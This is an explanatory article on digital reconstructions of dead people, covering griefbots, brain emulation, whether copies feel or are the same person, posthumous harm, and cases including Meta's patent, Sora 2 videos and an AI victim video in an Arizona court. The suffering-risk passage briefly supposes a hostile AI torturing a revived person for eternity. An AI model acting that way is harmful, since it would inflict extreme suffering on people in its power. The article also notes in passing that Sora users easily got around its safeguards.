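# Exploitation, coercion and malicious revival of reconstructed people

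## What a reconstruction is and who could be harmed by misusing it

People leave traces behind when they die: messages, recordings, photographs, DNA, and other people's memories of them. A reconstruction is a digital system that someone builds after a person's death to speak, act or think as that person did. Companies and private individuals already make the simplest kind, called griefbots, which are chatbots or avatars that imitate a dead person, usually for the bereaved. Reconstructions with minds are still hypothetical, though philosophers and futurists have argued about them for decades.

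Whoever holds a reconstruction can make it work, display it, question it or punish it, and can run as many copies as the hardware allows. Some writers also fear hostile revival, in which someone reconstructs a person to harm or use them, or without regard for what happens to them. How much harm this does depends on what the reconstruction is. A chatbot that recites slogans in a dead man's voice can distress his widow. If the chatbot could feel, it would be a victim too, and if it were the man himself, he would have been revived and made to recite slogans.

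### Rebuilding a person from traces

The cheapest method uses a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. A builder either trains the model further on the dead person's writings or puts them into its prompt, the material that the model processes before it answers. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes the prompting method for people who are still alive. The builder writes a book-length prompt about the person, then repeatedly corrects it as the person points out where the model goes wrong. If the person is dead, the corrections have to come from relatives and friends, who never had direct access to the person's thoughts.

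*Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* records one such attempt. Kiriluk, a Russian data scientist who died in September 2022, organised the first Moscow meetup of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. In early 2026 someone from his circle set out to reconstruct him and collected 2,000 pages of his private messages, 1,300 pages of his scientific publications, and recordings, photographs and recollections from his mother. For each reply, about two dozen smaller programs supply memories, moods and surroundings, and then two language models plan, write and edit the text. Kiriluk's closest friend found the style, slang and interests highly accurate, but the system forgets things, keeps returning to an unfinished PhD, and needs daily manual corrections. It costs a little over $100 a month to run.

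Turchin, in *You Only Live Twice*, describes what a far more capable AI might do with the same sort of material. In extrapolation, the AI takes a person's posts in order and predicts the next one, much as language models do now, without modeling a mind. In what Turchin calls model tweaking, the AI starts with a general model of the human mind, chooses its gender, implants memories, and keeps testing and adjusting it until its behavior matches the records. Turchin expects only a rough likeness from this. The most ambitious method simulates the person's whole life. The AI starts with the person's DNA and childhood circumstances, lets the simulated person grow up, steers events toward known outcomes, such as Homer writing the *Iliad*, and saves the mind at the moment of death.

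None of these methods recovers what left no trace. Turchin would fill the gaps with random choices, so the result would be one of many possible people who fit the same records. If the simulated person can feel, simulating a life also puts them through the original's illnesses and bereavements again, even if no holder does anything malicious. Turchin suggests skipping the unbearable moments, but concedes that the copy becomes less exact as the AI simulates less of the pain.

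### Scanning a preserved brain

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its thinking. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulations from models that only match a brain's outputs. Its example of the latter, a language model trained on someone's diary, fits griefbots exactly. Such a model picks up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory itself or report that there is none. A diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, so different brains could have produced the same diary.

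Nobody knows how much information would be enough to reconstruct a person. In *Classification of Approaches to Technological Resurrection*, Turchin and Chernyakov estimate between a gigabyte and a million gigabytes. The text file behind Kiriluk's chatbot is 4.2 megabytes, less than a two-hundredth of the lower figure.

To recover the rest, technicians would fix the dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. The slicing destroys the brain. Software would then trace the neurons from slice to slice, people would correct its mistakes, and modellers would turn the wiring diagram into a running program. This last step is especially difficult for people who are already dead, because modellers tune their simulated neurons against recordings of activity in living brains and, as Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge,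 nobody yet knows how to infer that activity from structure alone.

By December 2026, one of the two routes, griefbots, was on the market, and the other, scanning, had reached the fruit fly. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), a survey of schemes for outliving one's body, says that "mindclones", which are meant to be conscious, are available only "in unconscious formats". In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a replica of a fly's 139,255 neurons driving a simulated body. The simulated fly walks and grooms but cannot form a memory, Nexithon Technologies reports in *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). A human brain has about a million times as many neurons, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), which expects emulations of insect-sized brains within the decade. The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, thinks a human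 emulation is probably a few decades off. Stanford researchers plan to spend five years collecting data from which a digital twin of the human brain would learn, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about whether the twin is feasible or useful.

### Three grades of reconstruction

A reconstruction could be an imitation, a new being or a returned person, and who is harmed by forced work, display, interrogation or punishment depends on which it is. An imitation reproduces a person's outward behavior but feels nothing, so any victims would be other people. A new being has feelings and resembles the dead person like a twin who also has their memories, but it is somebody else, and it would be the victim. A returned person is the dead person living again, so the victim would be the person who died.

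| | Imitation | New being | Returned person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced work | Relatives; living workers whose pay it undercuts | The being, who never agreed to work | The dead person, back at work without consent |
| Display | Relatives; audiences who take it for the real person | The being, on show as someone it is not | The dead person, with no private life left |
| Interrogation | People whose secrets lie in the traces; people who believe invented answers | The being, under pressure about a life it never led | The dead person, who may have to betray others |
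| Punishment | Relatives who see it or hear of it | The being, who is innocent | The dead person, guilty or not |

Relatives and outsiders can be harmed in every column, and reconstructions that can feel are additional victims. The person who lived and died may also belong in every column, if the dead can be harmed at all.

Punishment shows most clearly why the grade matters. If someone reconstructs a war criminal to punish him and the reconstruction is an imitation, the punishment is only a performance. If it is a new being, the punisher tortures an innocent who remembers the crimes. The punishment reaches the criminal only if the reconstruction is the returned person. All three might plead in the same words, so to tell them apart the holder would need to know whether the system feels and whether it is the same person, and both questions are disputed.

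### Whether a digital system can feel

Computational functionalists hold that consciousness depends on carrying out the right computations, whatever the hardware. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes this as the popular view. If functionalism is correct, a faithful enough emulation of a brain would feel what the brain felt. Biological naturalists tie consciousness to living things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Anil Seth's 2025 argument that consciousness serves to regulate a precarious body that has to keep itself in existence. A program on a server has no such body.

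In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) makes a different argument against functionalism. Lerchner argues that physical processes are continuous and count as symbols only because an experiencing observer has sorted them into a finite set of meaningful states. On this account, computation presupposes a mind, so it cannot produce one. Lerchner accepts that a machine could be conscious, but only because of its physical make-up, not its program.

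*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), by Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues including Seth, clarifies the disagreement between the two camps by comparing a simulated hurricane with a simulated calculator. A simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet, because software leaves out the wind and water that make a hurricane. Critics of machine consciousness have long used this example to argue against simulated minds. But a simulated calculator really adds, because addition consists of logical steps that software can carry out. The hurricane argument therefore assumes its conclusion, since it works only if consciousness is more like weather than arithmetic. Using the calculator to argue for machine consciousness has the same flaw, since it assumes that consciousness is more like arithmetic.

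Some recent work makes the opposition less stark. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) argues that lacking biological tissue does not rule out consciousness in a machine, and that running on a digital computer neither rules it out nor guarantees it. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) treats biology as a guide to which kinds of information processing matter for consciousness, a view a functionalist could accept. A functionalist can also deny that anything on today's chips could be conscious, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* points out.

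Whether a reconstruction feels anything may also depend on how it was made. An emulation copies the inner workings of a brain, so a functionalist has a direct reason to think it feels. A language model trained on a dead person's letters copies the person's words but may produce them by quite different steps, so functionalism alone gives no reason to think that a griefbot feels what its original felt. Any argument that it has feelings has to start with the language model itself, and opinions on whether language models are conscious differ widely. Chandaria and colleagues built a statistical model that combines a reader's confidence in each family of theories with the evidence about a system. For current language models, it returned probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. The researchers warn against treating this as a measured range, since it shows only how much the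 answer depends on the assumptions they put in.

Asking a reconstruction whether it feels anything does not help much, because a system built to reproduce human reports will produce them whether or not there is any feeling behind them. Kiriluk's chatbot writes of itching legs, an aching back and spikes in blood sugar because a "body signals" module in its code picks complaints by weighted chance, with a rule that blood sugar must not come up again for 25 messages. One commenter on the project compared the language model to Balzac, who could drink coffee and think about his sentence while describing a character weeping over a dead lover. The commenter also warned that engineers who compress a brain emulation to make it run more cheaply might remove the experience and keep the words "ouch, that hurts". The project's defender in that exchange agreed that the chatbot's reports are no evidence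 of real emotion. A holder could also instruct a system that does have feelings to deny them.

Even a conscious system might not suffer. Chandaria and colleagues set out a 2021 argument by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger that suffering requires four conditions together. The system must be conscious, it must have a model of itself that makes its states seem its own, some of those states must be negative, and it must be unable to distance itself from them by recognising them as mere representations. On this account, a developer can prevent suffering by reliably leaving out any one of the four. This protects against accidental suffering, but not against someone who revives a person in order to hurt them, because that builder would want all four.

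### Whether a copy is the same person

On the psychological view of personal identity, a person continues if their memories, intentions and character continue. Hopes of revival mostly rest on some version of this view. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, calls brain preservation followed by uploading a cure for death. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks, which stays the same while the molecules constantly change. Turchin and Chernyakov distinguish the question of how similar two minds are from the question of whether a person's copy would be that person. They argue that any difference between a person and a perfect copy of all their information would be impossible to measure. They also propose that a copy is probably close enough if it differs from the original by no more than what a person forgets overnight, since people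 still wake up as themselves.

Other philosophers hold that a person is a living human body, or a human animal. Eric Olson is the best-known recent defender of the biological version. A human animal can survive losing all its memories, and it does not stay alive just because a program has acquired them. If Olson is right, no digital reconstruction, however exact, will be a returned person. Mladin (2024) reaches a similar conclusion on broader grounds in *AI and the Afterlife*, a report for the Christian think tank Theos, arguing that identity grows out of the whole body, including the gut's extensive nervous system, and out of relationships and surroundings. Much of Mladin's evidence concerns how people become who they are. An advocate of the psychological view can accept all of it and still say that the resulting character could continue elsewhere.

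Copying is a harder problem for that view. Suppose a holder starts two copies of the same dead woman, and both remember her wedding equally well. They cannot both be her, since one may be working while the other stands idle, and neither has a better claim to be her. Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body and two people wake up with his memories and character. Parfit argued that neither is the original man, but that the man has lost nothing he would have kept if only one of them had woken. He concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity rather than identity. In his view, any cause can sustain these, and they may be strong or weak.

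If Parfit is right, people who dread revival can take little comfort in the thought that "it won't really be me." That may be true, but they would still have the same sort of reason to care about each faithful copy as about their own future. They would not have that reason to worry about a chatbot made from a few hundred messages, even if it felt something, because its connection to them would be too weak. On this view, the difference between a new being and a returned person is a matter of degree. That difference matters little when a holder is deciding whether to inflict pain, since pain is bad for whoever feels it, but it does matter for questions of guilt and for what living people should fear on their own behalf.

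### Whether anyone can harm the dead

The only reconstructions in use are imitations, and if they feel nothing, misusing them can harm only other people. Philosophers have long disputed whether the dead person can be one of those harmed. Epicurus argued in the *Letter to Menoeceus* that everything good or bad for us lies in sensation, which ends at death. Death is absent while we exist, and we no longer exist once it comes, so a dead person is never badly off. On this argument, a firm that uses an imitation of a dead actor to advertise something he despised may wrong his children but does not harm him.

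Joel Feinberg replied in *Harm to Others* (1984) that harming someone means setting back their interests, which can happen without the person feeling anything. A man whose friends slander him behind his back loses his good name even if he never finds out. People likewise want their children to thrive, their secrets to stay secret and their work to survive, and they want these outcomes themselves, not the pleasure of seeing them. If an undetected setback can harm the living, Feinberg saw no reason why such harm should end at death.

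That leaves the question of who the victim is and when the harm occurs. George Pitcher argued in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984) that the victim is the living person, as he or she was before death. The later event makes it true that the person's interests were always going to be defeated, but it does not cause anything in the past. Pitcher noted that if the world were to end during the next presidency, the current president would already be the second-to-last, though nobody could know it.

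Some philosophers still defend the Epicurean view, as James Stacey Taylor does at length in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012). Pitcher's account does have the odd implication that a woman can suffer a misfortune during her life that makes no difference to any day of it. But the Epicurean view has the awkward implication that the slandered man is unharmed as long as nobody tells him. Most people seem to find that harder to believe, judging by how seriously they take wills and deathbed promises. The ethicists Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi, whose proposal Mladin discusses, avoid the dispute by likening digital remains to human remains. They would treat a dead person's data as an "informational corpse" with a value of its own, which companies may not use merely for profit. Mladin questions whether data deserve the standing of a body.

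On Feinberg and Pitcher's view, any imitation that a dead person would have refused could harm that person, even though the program feels nothing. Epicurus argued that the dead cannot be harmed because there is nobody left to harm, but his argument would not apply to a person who had been brought back.

### Speed-up and suffering risk

A digital mind need not live at the pace of a biological one. Its speed-up is the number of years it lives through in one calendar year. At a speed-up of 1,000, a program left running over a weekend gives its occupant about five and a half years. Metzinger worries in particular that conscious systems able to suffer could also run at high speed and in many copies. Even counting the victims might be difficult. David Chalmers, whose 2026 analysis Chandaria and colleagues describe, argues that a user may be talking to a separate "thread" in each conversation, so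 one widely used model could contain a subject for every open chat if its threads were conscious.

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far. The suffering of one reconstruction over a human lifespan, however terrible, falls far short of that. Turchin applies the term to a hostile AI that tortures a revived person for eternity, where a single victim's suffering could reach that scale because it never ends. Over any shorter period, a holder would need an enormous number of copies, an extreme speed-up, or both to cause that much suffering.

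## Fifty AI recreations of the dead and who profits from them

Most imitations of the dead serve ordinary purposes, such as selling a product, promoting a cause or easing grief. *Artificially alive* (Divon and Pentzold, 2025), published online in the journal *New Media and Society* in December 2025, analyses 50 of them from the United States, Europe, the Near East and East Asia. Tom Divon studies internet culture at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Christian Pentzold is a professor of communication at Leipzig University.

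In *AI Can Make the Dead Talk*, an allAfrica essay about the research, the two researchers say they collected more than 70 cases and note that such videos are especially common on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. They recorded the data and AI tools behind each case and the people or institutions that used them, then compared the cases by purpose. This method is good for identifying kinds of recreation, but it cannot show how common each kind is, because the researchers went looking for examples and nobody has a complete list to sample from.

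### Stars, victims and relatives

Divon and Pentzold sort the cases into three modes. In "spectacularization", someone restages a famous dead person as entertainment. The Jerusalem Post, which interviewed Divon, describes an AI Whitney Houston covering "Bohemian Rhapsody" and an AI Freddie Mercury singing Houston's "I Will Always Love You". For Israel's Independence Day in 2023, a television production recreated the voice and image of the Israeli singer Ofra Haza, who died in 2000, for a duet with the pop star Noa Kirel on one of Kirel's songs. Others have turned Queen Elizabeth II into a rapper.

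The second mode, "sociopoliticization", reanimates victims of violence for a cause. In one set of videos, a woman who was raped and murdered in Tanzania warns others not to travel alone. In another, a woman tells how her husband killed her, as a lesson about domestic violence. A likeness of Christopher Pelkey, who was shot dead in a road-rage incident, addressed an Arizona court.

Some of the makers in this group are the victims' families. During the war between Israel and Hamas, relatives of dead Israeli soldiers and police officers made videos from WhatsApp voice notes and other recordings. In the videos, the dead men tell their families they love them, but they also declare that the war is just and praise their own sacrifice. Even a mother who knows her son's beliefs well may not know about doubts he kept from her, and strangers who watch the video will assume he was as certain as it makes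 him sound.

"Mundanization" is the everyday use of chatbots or synthetic video to talk to a dead parent, partner or child. The University of Colorado Boulder describes a South Korean television documentary in which a mother, Jang Ji-Sun, meets a simulation of her daughter Na Yeon. According to the University of Georgia's *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?*, companies such as HereAfter AI, StoryFile and Eternos sell conversational recreations, but many mourners use cheaper, general-purpose companion chatbots. The article also cites a forecast that the "digital legacy market" will reach $78.98 billion by 2034. That label can cover much besides recreations of the dead, so the figure is a poor guide to what anyone earns from them.

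### What the researchers mean by spectral labor

Divon and Pentzold coined the term spectral labor for what they think all three modes have in common. The researchers' press release, AlphaGalileo's *Artificially Alive*, says the dead are "made to work". They supply data, a likeness and an emotional pull on the living, which other people extract, circulate and make money from, though the dead never agreed to it.

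The gains need not be financial. The press release cites Charlie Kirk, the murdered American activist, whose likeness could go on spreading his ideology to new audiences. Whoever runs the likeness gets his influence without the limits of working with a living campaigner, who can change his mind, refuse an invitation or answer for what he said. A singer's likeness also brings in an audience, and a dead father's voice gives a grieving daughter a reason to keep paying for a subscription.

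### Meta's patent for a dead user's account

Most of the cases in the study were small projects. In December 2025, the US patent office granted Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, a patent on a much larger one, which would simulate users who are taking a long break from social media or have died. Meta filed for the patent in November 2023, with its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, as the primary author, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta patents AI that could keep you posting from beyond the grave* (2026).

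The system would start with a general language model and train it further on one person's activity, including comments, likes, shares and messages. Some of the material could come from outside Meta's platforms. Camateros-Mann's *AI to Die for* lists purchases, web page visits and responses to advertisements. A bot would then monitor the person's feed. If a friend posted a holiday photograph, the model would predict how the person would have reacted, and the bot would react that way under the person's name, with a like, a comment or a private message.

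According to the law firm Reed Smith, the patented software could also turn the model's replies into speech for a phone call, or combine them with generated video to simulate a video call. Meta could keep several models of the same user, each trained on data up to a certain age. The Deep Dive's *Meta Secures AI Patent To Simulate Absent Accounts, Even After Death* gives the patent's examples as 20, 25 and 30. A widow could in principle chat with a simulation of her husband at the age he was when they met.

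Bosworth's rationale is that other users have a worse experience when someone they follow stops posting, and that the effect is "much more severe and permanent" when that person has died. In *Want to live forever?* (Munis, 2026), Elaine Kasket, a psychologist who has studied digital remains for two decades, says this reasoning treats death as "an engagement problem". In *Death isn't the end* (Bradley, 2026), Edina Harbinja, a law professor at Birmingham, says the commercial appeal includes more engagement, more content and more data for training future AI.

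A Meta spokesperson told Bradley that the company has "no plans to move forward with" the system, and that it files patents to disclose concepts and does not always develop them. Microsoft obtained an earlier patent on chatbots that imitate particular people, including dead ones, and never made the product. Tim O'Brien, who then managed Microsoft's AI programs, called the idea "disturbing". When relatives ask Meta to memorialise a dead user's account, the company currently adds the word "Remembering" to the profile and stops anyone from logging in.

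Divon nevertheless thinks the patent could be a turning point because of its scale. He told 404 Media, in *Meta's AI Patent to Simulate Dead People*, that in the cases he studied, a family, museum, campaign group or startup had usually set out to recreate a particular person for a particular reason. If a platform offered simulation as a standard function, nobody would have to make that decision for each person. Divon worries that people who didn't object while alive could then be treated as having agreed.

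*Big Tech is Becoming the Executor of the Dead* (Bennett and Bennett, 2026) cites an Oxford Internet Institute estimate that Facebook, if it still exists in 2070, could have more dead users than living ones. It also points out that most people never formally arrange what happens to their accounts.

The patent lets users choose what the system may learn from. They could allow it to use their public comments but not their private messages, or exclude conversations with family. But someone who lets it learn from their comments so that it can cover for them during a holiday has not obviously agreed to let it keep commenting after they die. How far Divon's worry applies would depend on the default. If simulation after death were opt-in, a platform with billions of users might simulate millions of dead people who had agreed to it. Most of the people simulated under an opt-out system would never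 have thought about it.

### Dead public figures on Sora 2

OpenAI had already tried something close to the second default with famous people. On September 30, 2025, it released Sora 2, which let users generate realistic ten-second videos and share them in an app. Living users could decide whether others could put them in videos, but anyone could make videos of dead celebrities and historical figures.

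Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) reported that by mid-October, fake footage of Martin Luther King Jr. showed him stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and acting out racial stereotypes. Other videos showed the physicist Stephen Hawking doing tricks in his wheelchair. Strangers also sent AI videos of the dead to their families. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) reported complaints from two daughters. "Please, just stop sending me AI videos of Dad," wrote Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014. Kelly Carlin-McCall, daughter of the comedian George Carlin, said she was getting emails about such videos every day and found it "overwhelming, and depressing".

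OpenAI changed its position several times in a little over two weeks. Within days of the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the app would stop using likenesses by default and let rights holders opt in. But on October 8 Axios reported a different rule for the dead: the estates of "recently deceased" public figures could ask OpenAI not to use the figures' likenesses. The company did not explain how recent a death had to be. On October 16 it blocked videos of King at his estate's request. OpenAI and the estate said in a joint statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. OpenAI's offer to take requests no longer mentioned recent deaths.

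The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora* noted that estates still had to opt out by asking for removal, and cited an anonymous source who said there was no formal process for asking.

OpenAI maintained throughout that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. This is a serious argument, since satirists and film-makers have long put words into the mouths of dead politicians, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule that OpenAI adopted. A biographer does not need permission from King's children to publish an unflattering book, so if the videos deserved the same protection, the estate's complaint should not have been enough to remove them. If the dead person's own wishes were what counted, OpenAI should not have waited for a complaint, since doing so mostly rewarded families who were organised enough to object.

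OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the Sora app. AP (2026) reported that the company had cracked down on videos of figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. and Michael Jackson only after an outcry from estates and an actors' union. iAfrica reports that Sora made only an estimated $2.1 million from in-app purchases over its lifetime, for videos of every kind, and that users easily got around its safeguards. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wound down a $1 billion deal with Disney.

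The videos continued to circulate after the app shut down. In August 2026 Williams's three children reopened his Instagram account to publish genuine photographs, recordings and memories and to counter the AI copies, as Venzhega (2026) reported in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, citing *Variety*. A month later Zelda Williams again asked people to stop. Donaldson (2026), in *Stop Making AI Videos of Robin Williams!*, stresses that Robin Williams said explicitly during his life that he did not want this sort of use.

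### The chatbot of Jennifer Crecente

A former boyfriend murdered Jennifer Crecente in 2006, when she was 18 and in her last year of high school in Texas. On October 2, 2024, her father, Drew Crecente, received an automatic alert that her name had appeared online. It led him to Character.AI, a site where anyone can create a chatbot for others to talk to. Someone had made one with Jennifer's name and yearbook photograph, *The Washington Post* and *Business Insider* reported that month. A counter on the page showed at least 69 conversations.

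The profile described her as a journalist with expertise in video games, which she had never been. Her uncle, Brian Crecente, founded the gaming site Kotaku, and the error may have come from confusing the two. Compared with Kiriluk's chatbot, this was barely a reconstruction, but her father was no less shocked. He had run a charity in her name against teenage dating violence since her death.

Drew Crecente asked Character.AI to delete the chatbot and ensure nobody could use his daughter's name or likeness again. His brother complained publicly on X, and the company replied that it was removing the bot for breaking its rule against impersonation. The company enforced this existing rule only after the victim's family had found the violation.

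Before the end of the month, *The Telegraph* had found more chatbots of dead teenagers on the site. They imitated Brianna Ghey, whom two other teenagers murdered in England in 2023, and Molly Russell, who died at 14 after viewing material about suicide online. Character.AI deleted those too. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, but this does not restrict whom the chatbots may imitate.

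King's estate and Crecente's father both got what they asked for, at least in the immediate case. The estate had a name OpenAI could not ignore, while Crecente's father relied on a search alert and a brother with a public following. A family with neither might never learn that a chatbot of their relative exists.

### Whether the dead do any work

The word "labor" fits some of these cases better than others. Work normally requires a worker, someone who spends time and effort on a task and would rather be paid for it. The dead woman in a recreated concert makes no effort, and neither does the software, if it feels nothing. The engineers, musicians and stagehands do the work. On this view, if the producer has wronged the singer, it is by taking her likeness and keeping the money it earns. The law already recognises that wrong. In California, for instance, heirs own the rights to a public figure's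 likeness for 70 years after death. If a company prints Houston's face on T-shirts without a licence, it owes her estate money, but nobody would say it had made her work.

Divon and Pentzold concede more of this than their term suggests. In their essay, they call the recreated dead "puppets" that have no agency and move according to someone else's will. Divon puts "work" in quotation marks when he explains the idea to 404 Media. He is concerned with whether people should keep generating social and economic value after death when they never meaningfully agreed to do so. On that reading, the labor consists in being a source of value, which requires no exertion.

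But the T-shirt comparison overlooks that a T-shirt reproduces an existing image, whereas an AI Houston produces a performance that Houston never gave. While she was alive, a producer who wanted her to sing "Bohemian Rhapsody" had to persuade her, pay her and accept a refusal. With the software, the producer gets the same kind of result without negotiating with her. Although nobody is working, it makes sense to describe this as getting work out of someone.

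Kasket offers another defence of the word. In an essay for the University of Helsinki, she borrows Karl Marx's term "dead labour", which he used for the machines, tools and buildings that earlier workers made and that later owners profit from. She suggests that digital remains are the equivalent in a knowledge economy. The comparison fits Houston, who worked on the recordings from which software learns to copy her voice and could not have priced this use of them into her contracts. It doesn't fit Jennifer Crecente, who did no work by sitting for a yearbook photograph. Marx was also objecting to the power that owning machines gives employers over living workers, not complaining on behalf of the people who built the machines.

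The rival description, appropriation of a likeness and its earnings, fits other cases less well. In September 2026 the Swedish bearings manufacturer SKF released a 99-second advertisement in which an AI Greta Garbo talks about energy lost to friction. Garbo made her last film in 1941 and avoided interviews and photographers for most of the years until her death in 1990. Her family approved the advertisement, so SKF stole nothing from her heirs. Craig Reisfield, a great-nephew who helps to manage her legacy, called it touching, according to SmarterArticles' *Greta Garbo Asked to Be Let Alone* (2026), which draws on *The Guardian*'s reporting. Any remaining objection must be on Garbo's own behalf, because she guarded her privacy and nobody could ask her. The videos of dead soldiers are even harder to call a theft of earnings, since their families made them and seem to have had no commercial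 purpose. If there is a wrong, it is attributing opinions to a man who can no longer correct them.

Consent explains these cases better than either labor or earnings. Divon and Pentzold's definition also depends on it, since they count the dead as *involuntary* sources. Suppose a singer signs a contract before her death that allows a company to stage new concerts with her likeness. The software does the same thing with or without the contract, and the company may earn just as much, but by their definition this is no longer spectral labor. The remaining charge is that people are using the dead in ways the dead did not agree to, often for gain. On Feinberg's view of posthumous harm, that can wrong the dead person. Epicurus would count only harm to the living, such as Zelda Williams and Drew Crecente.

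Using the term "forced labor" so broadly also creates a problem. If anyone ever builds a reconstruction that can feel and makes it work without pay, the term will describe its situation literally. Writers who have already applied it to recreations that can't feel will have trouble explaining why this case is so much worse.

### Competition for living performers

Living workers could lose jobs to recreations of the dead, whether or not the dead do any work. Power looms took work from weavers even though what a loom does isn't labor, and a recreated actor can do the same to living actors. In Israel, an advertiser used the likeness of the late actor Yehuda Barkan, with his family's approval, to sell hamburgers, which a living actor could have done instead. Divon told The Jerusalem Post that AI may replace some of the actors and social media figures who present products, as well as models who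 advertise skin care.

The actress Chaley Rose is one of many people in entertainment worried about Sora's technology (Michigan Public, 2025). Tamara Kneese, who wrote a book about death on digital platforms, says in the University of Helsinki's *Mining the dead* that unions now fight over the replacement of living workers with dead ones. The American actors' union won new protections against AI after its 2023 strike.

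Kasket thinks workers outside Hollywood, such as university lecturers, should want similar protection. In early 2021 a student at Concordia University in Canada emailed François-Marc Gagnon, the lecturer on his online art history course. He got no reply and discovered that Gagnon had died about two years earlier. The university had kept using his recorded lectures. An imitation trained on a professor's lectures and letters could also answer students' emails, and Kasket asks who would choose a newly qualified physicist over an interactive Stephen Hawking.

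None of this shows how many jobs AI recreations of the dead have taken from living actors, and the number may still be small. SKF wanted Garbo for her fame and her best-known line, "I want to be alone", which no living actress could have delivered to the same effect. Without her, the company might have hired someone else for a different advertisement or made none. An AI performer that imitates nobody could also take work from actors.

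The one difference between the dead and other competitors is who licenses their likeness. A living star who licenses a digital double still belongs to a profession, may later need the union and can join a strike. After a star dies, the decision usually passes to heirs, who collect the fees and have no wages of their own at stake. When *The Guardian* asked Reisfield whether the digital Garbo might be used for other jobs, he said he wouldn't say no and suggested a film role.

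## The AI video of Christopher Pelkey in an Arizona court

Christopher Pelkey's family used an AI video of him to address the judge who was about to sentence the man who had killed him. They told the court that the video was artificial, and Pelkey's sister tried not to give him opinions he might not have held. An appeals court still found that the video had made the sentencing unfair.

On the afternoon of November 13, 2021, Pelkey and Gabriel Horcasitas were waiting at a red light in Chandler, near Phoenix. Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, got out of his truck and walked toward Horcasitas's car, and Horcasitas shot him, according to Springfield News-Sun's *AI-generated video gave victim a voice at his killer's sentencing in Arizona*. Horcasitas claimed self-defense. The docket of the Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* (2026) lists two jury trials, in the spring of 2023 and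 in March 2025. The first jury found Horcasitas guilty, but a court vacated the verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). The second jury convicted him of manslaughter.

### The script and the hearing

Before sentencing, an American court usually hears victim impact statements, in which victims or their relatives describe what the crime did to them. Pelkey's older sister, Stacey Wales, struggled to write hers and kept thinking about what her brother would have said. She also wrote a script for him. Her husband, Tim, and his business partner, who had made similar videos of dead founders and chief executives for corporate clients, spent days animating a photograph of Pelkey so that he seemed to speak her words. The software supplied only a face and a voice, unlike Kiriluk's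 chatbot, which composes its own replies.

Wales told Martinson (2025), in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, that she set limits on what she would write. She thought her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas but felt only he could make that choice, so she had the figure say that he believed in forgiveness in general. She also did not request a particular sentence in the script, because she did not know how many years he would have wanted.

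The night before the hearing, Wales told her lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, about the video. Gattuso hesitated because she had never heard of anyone doing this in an Arizona court, but she changed her mind after watching it, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025). Arizona does not require victims to disclose their statements in advance, and neither the judge nor the defense knew about the video beforehand.

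On May 1, 2025, ten people spoke for Pelkey, and nearly 50 had written to the judge. Wales spoke last and then played the video. It ran for almost four minutes and included some real footage of her brother. The animated Pelkey began by saying he was a version of Chris Pelkey "recreated through AI". Later in the video, he called it "a true representation" of who he had been. He told Horcasitas that in another life they "probably could have been friends", and said he believed "in forgiveness and in God who forgives".

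Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, found the video "cringe" but did not object, because victims have so much freedom in victim impact statements that he saw no grounds to.

### The judge's praise and the sentence

The judge, Todd Lang, said, "I loved that AI." He called the video genuine and said that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas matched how others had described his character that day. CBS News reported that the family had asked for the maximum sentence, but Lang said he had not heard Pelkey ask for it.

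Lang knew the words weren't Pelkey's own. He told the relatives that they had let Pelkey speak "as you saw it", the Springfield News-Sun reported. Yet he drew conclusions that make sense only if Pelkey was the speaker. When a living victim talks warmly about forgiveness to the man who shot him and requests no particular punishment, a judge can reasonably infer that he has forgiven the man and doesn't want the harshest sentence. But Wales had deliberately avoided forgiving Horcasitas on her brother's behalf, and she left the sentence out of the video because she didn't know his view on it.

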